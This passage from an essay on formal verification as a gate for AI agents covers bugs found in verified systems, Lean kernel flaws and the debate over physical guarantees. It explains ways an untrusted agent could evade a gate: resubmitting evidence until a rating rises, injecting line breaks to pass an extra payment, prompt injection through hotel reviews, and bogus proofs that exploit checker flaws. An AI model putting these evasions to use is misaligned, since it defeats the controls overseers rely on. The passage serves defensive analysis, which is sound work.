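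The contract's wording has a similar loophole. The recorded rating applies to "the same hotel and evidence", so an agent that can choose the photos might submit new ones until the rating rises. Allowing only one rating per hotel would prevent this, and so would having the gate collect the evidence. Neither change would stop a hotel from planting instructions for the model in its reviews.

### Where verified systems have failed

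Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet and two other distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data on several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols that keep the copies consistent.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi's shim assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, so the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Verdi also erased the old copy of its data on disk before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another failure occurred in code that Coq had generated from a verified program, which ran out of stack memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind.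 The proof did not rule this out because it did not cover memory use.

Another of these bugs could easily appear in a gate. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not escape those characters in a client's data, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. Similarly, an agent that could put a line break in a payee's name might get a second payment past a gate that had checked only one. Moon and Varshney's theorem likewise assumes that the code that turns the model's raw output into typed actions is correct.

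Two of the remaining five bugs were in specifications and three were in verification tools. One of the tool bugs was in IronFleet's build program, which accepted a program unless the prover found a problem. It read the verifier's first message and ignored a later one reporting that the prover had crashed, so after a crash it reported every program as verified, including programs that asserted a falsehood. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash on start-up because it included incompatible libraries.

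The verified code did very well. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs among 555 bugs reported over a year in four unverified distributed systems. They warn against comparing that total with the 16 bugs found in the verified systems, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Their test tools, which examine only the unverified parts of the verified systems, can detect 13 of those 16 bugs.

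A test in April 2026 had a similar result. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that for any data under 1 gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes removing the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and then having Claude attack it. In about 106 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code.

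It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the module that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems and used the file size stated in the archive without checking it. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes, calculated in 64-bit arithmetic. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read far more data into them. Every Lean program that stored byte arrays relied on this calculation, and no proof about lean-zip covered it.

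### Faults in the checker

Proof checkers have had serious bugs too. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a kernel flaw, which the developers fixed in July, let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even when the user checked the submission with comparator, a tool for comparing it with the agreed statement. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this flaw but had a different one until shortly before then. The person who discovered the Lean flaw showed that a single proof could exploit both.

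In September the developers fixed three more flaws, all found by OpenAI's internal models, that made it possible to prove a contradiction (Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026)). The first was in the kernel's record of which expressions it had found equal. If the record showed that A equals B and B equals C, the kernel also treated A and C as equal, although its own test could not always confirm this. Its results therefore depended on the order of the comparisons, which a specially built input could exploit. A bogus proof that used the second flaw also passed nanoda. The third flaw was in the runtime, where a 32-bit counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

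The same release fixed a string function whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had used a bug of this kind to make Lean display a very short bogus proof of the theorem as checked, whereas Anthropic's genuine proof has 13 million lines.

Each kernel flaw can be triggered only by input that somebody builds on purpose, so the flaws hardly matter to a team that verifies its own code but are a serious risk for a gate that accepts proofs from an untrusted agent. AI models have now shown that they can find such flaws. A gate can reduce the risk by running several checkers. If its obligations need only arithmetic, it can also refuse any proof that defines new data types or runs its own programs. That would probably have blocked the July exploit, which needed both.

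### The dispute over physical harm

Effects on bodies, buildings and machines are the hardest to model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued for extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. He was responding mainly to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal and to the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues.

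Dickson began by saying that no DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it can't make smallpox, and no drone with a proof that it can't crash. Such proofs would be very valuable, so if they were practical, some should already exist. Omohundro replied that people had rarely used formal methods because the proofs took so much labour, and that AI would soon remove most of that labour.

For software, the proofs of 2026 support Omohundro. Dickson had also expected AI to give little help with formal models until it was too late to matter, and Omohundro agreed that this was the biggest challenge. AI now writes the proofs, but the weak results on faithful models and specifications suggest that Dickson's concern about modelling still applies. The major results of 2026 are all about programs, and none covers a physical system such as a drone flying in wind.

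Dickson next argued that guarantees about physical behaviour can at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges, which engineers design using approximate models whose limits they know. Many of these bridges have stood for centuries. Lean could check that a new design follows the engineers' rules.

Omohundro also pointed out that long-term predictions don't always require a simulation. A weight on an ideal spring obeys *mx*″ = −*kx*, where *m* is its mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from rest. Let *v* be its speed. Its energy is

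*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

and the rate of change of *E* is *v*(*mx*″ + *kx*), which is always 0. The weight can therefore never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from rest, however long it swings. The energy is an invariant, like *s* + *r* = 500 in the invoice script. Friction only reduces *E*, so the limit also holds for a spring with friction. It no longer holds if somebody pushes the weight.

The critics' main reply is that design rules for bridges work because engineers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow all the rules and exploit what they leave out. Omohundro accepts that present engineering practice may not withstand powerful AI, and proposes proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers. Such a proof would be much stronger than a test, but it would cover only the attacks in that class, so the model of the attacker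 has to be right as well.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the whole scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to establish that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why. Defenders of the scheme answer that every engineering discipline simplifies the world to make its problems solvable, and that security always needs a model of the attacker.

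Both sides therefore need a threat analysis. A proof adds the assurance that no combination of actions within the model leads to the harm. This helps a lot when the remaining question is easier than the original one, such as whether a bank respects a payment cap, but it helps little when the remaining question is how a new virus behaves in the human body.

Whether a claim about the world can be proved depends on how detailed the model is. In 2024, a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six people. One critic observed that proving the ship would keep its power is impossible at the level of basic physics but trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro replied that the aim is to limit the probability of failure and the damage it causes, not to prevent every failure. But a calculated probability also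 depends on the model. Dickson doubts that accepting less certainty saves much work, because a guarantee with 50% confidence on a question like whether a DNA machine will cause harm would need nearly as detailed a model as one close to 100%.

Dickson's strongest example is the DNA synthesiser. Proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless might require simulating whole human bodies, with some 36 trillion cells each, for years. Omohundro answered that nobody had proposed this, and that the machine would print only sequences that an authority had approved and cryptographically signed. Its hardware would delete its keys if anyone tampered with it.

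With this design, the proof has to establish that the machine prints nothing without a valid signature, rather than that it prints nothing harmful. This is a safety property that a gate can enforce. The 2026 proofs make the software part of the design much more realistic, since checking a signature is a smaller job than the cryptography that AlphaProof Code verified for Signal. The proofs do not help the authority decide which sequences to sign. Its committee is a fixed expert, and the guarantee is only as good as the committee's judgement. The proofs also do not establish that the tamper sensor will detect a drill.

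The proposal also needs complete mediation, meaning that every synthesiser must enforce the controls. In 2024 a buyer could get one without them for a few thousand dollars, and a proof about a new machine doesn't restrict the old ones. Omohundro expects society to replace its unsafe infrastructure only after large AI-powered attacks have begun, and he wants the designs to be ready by then.
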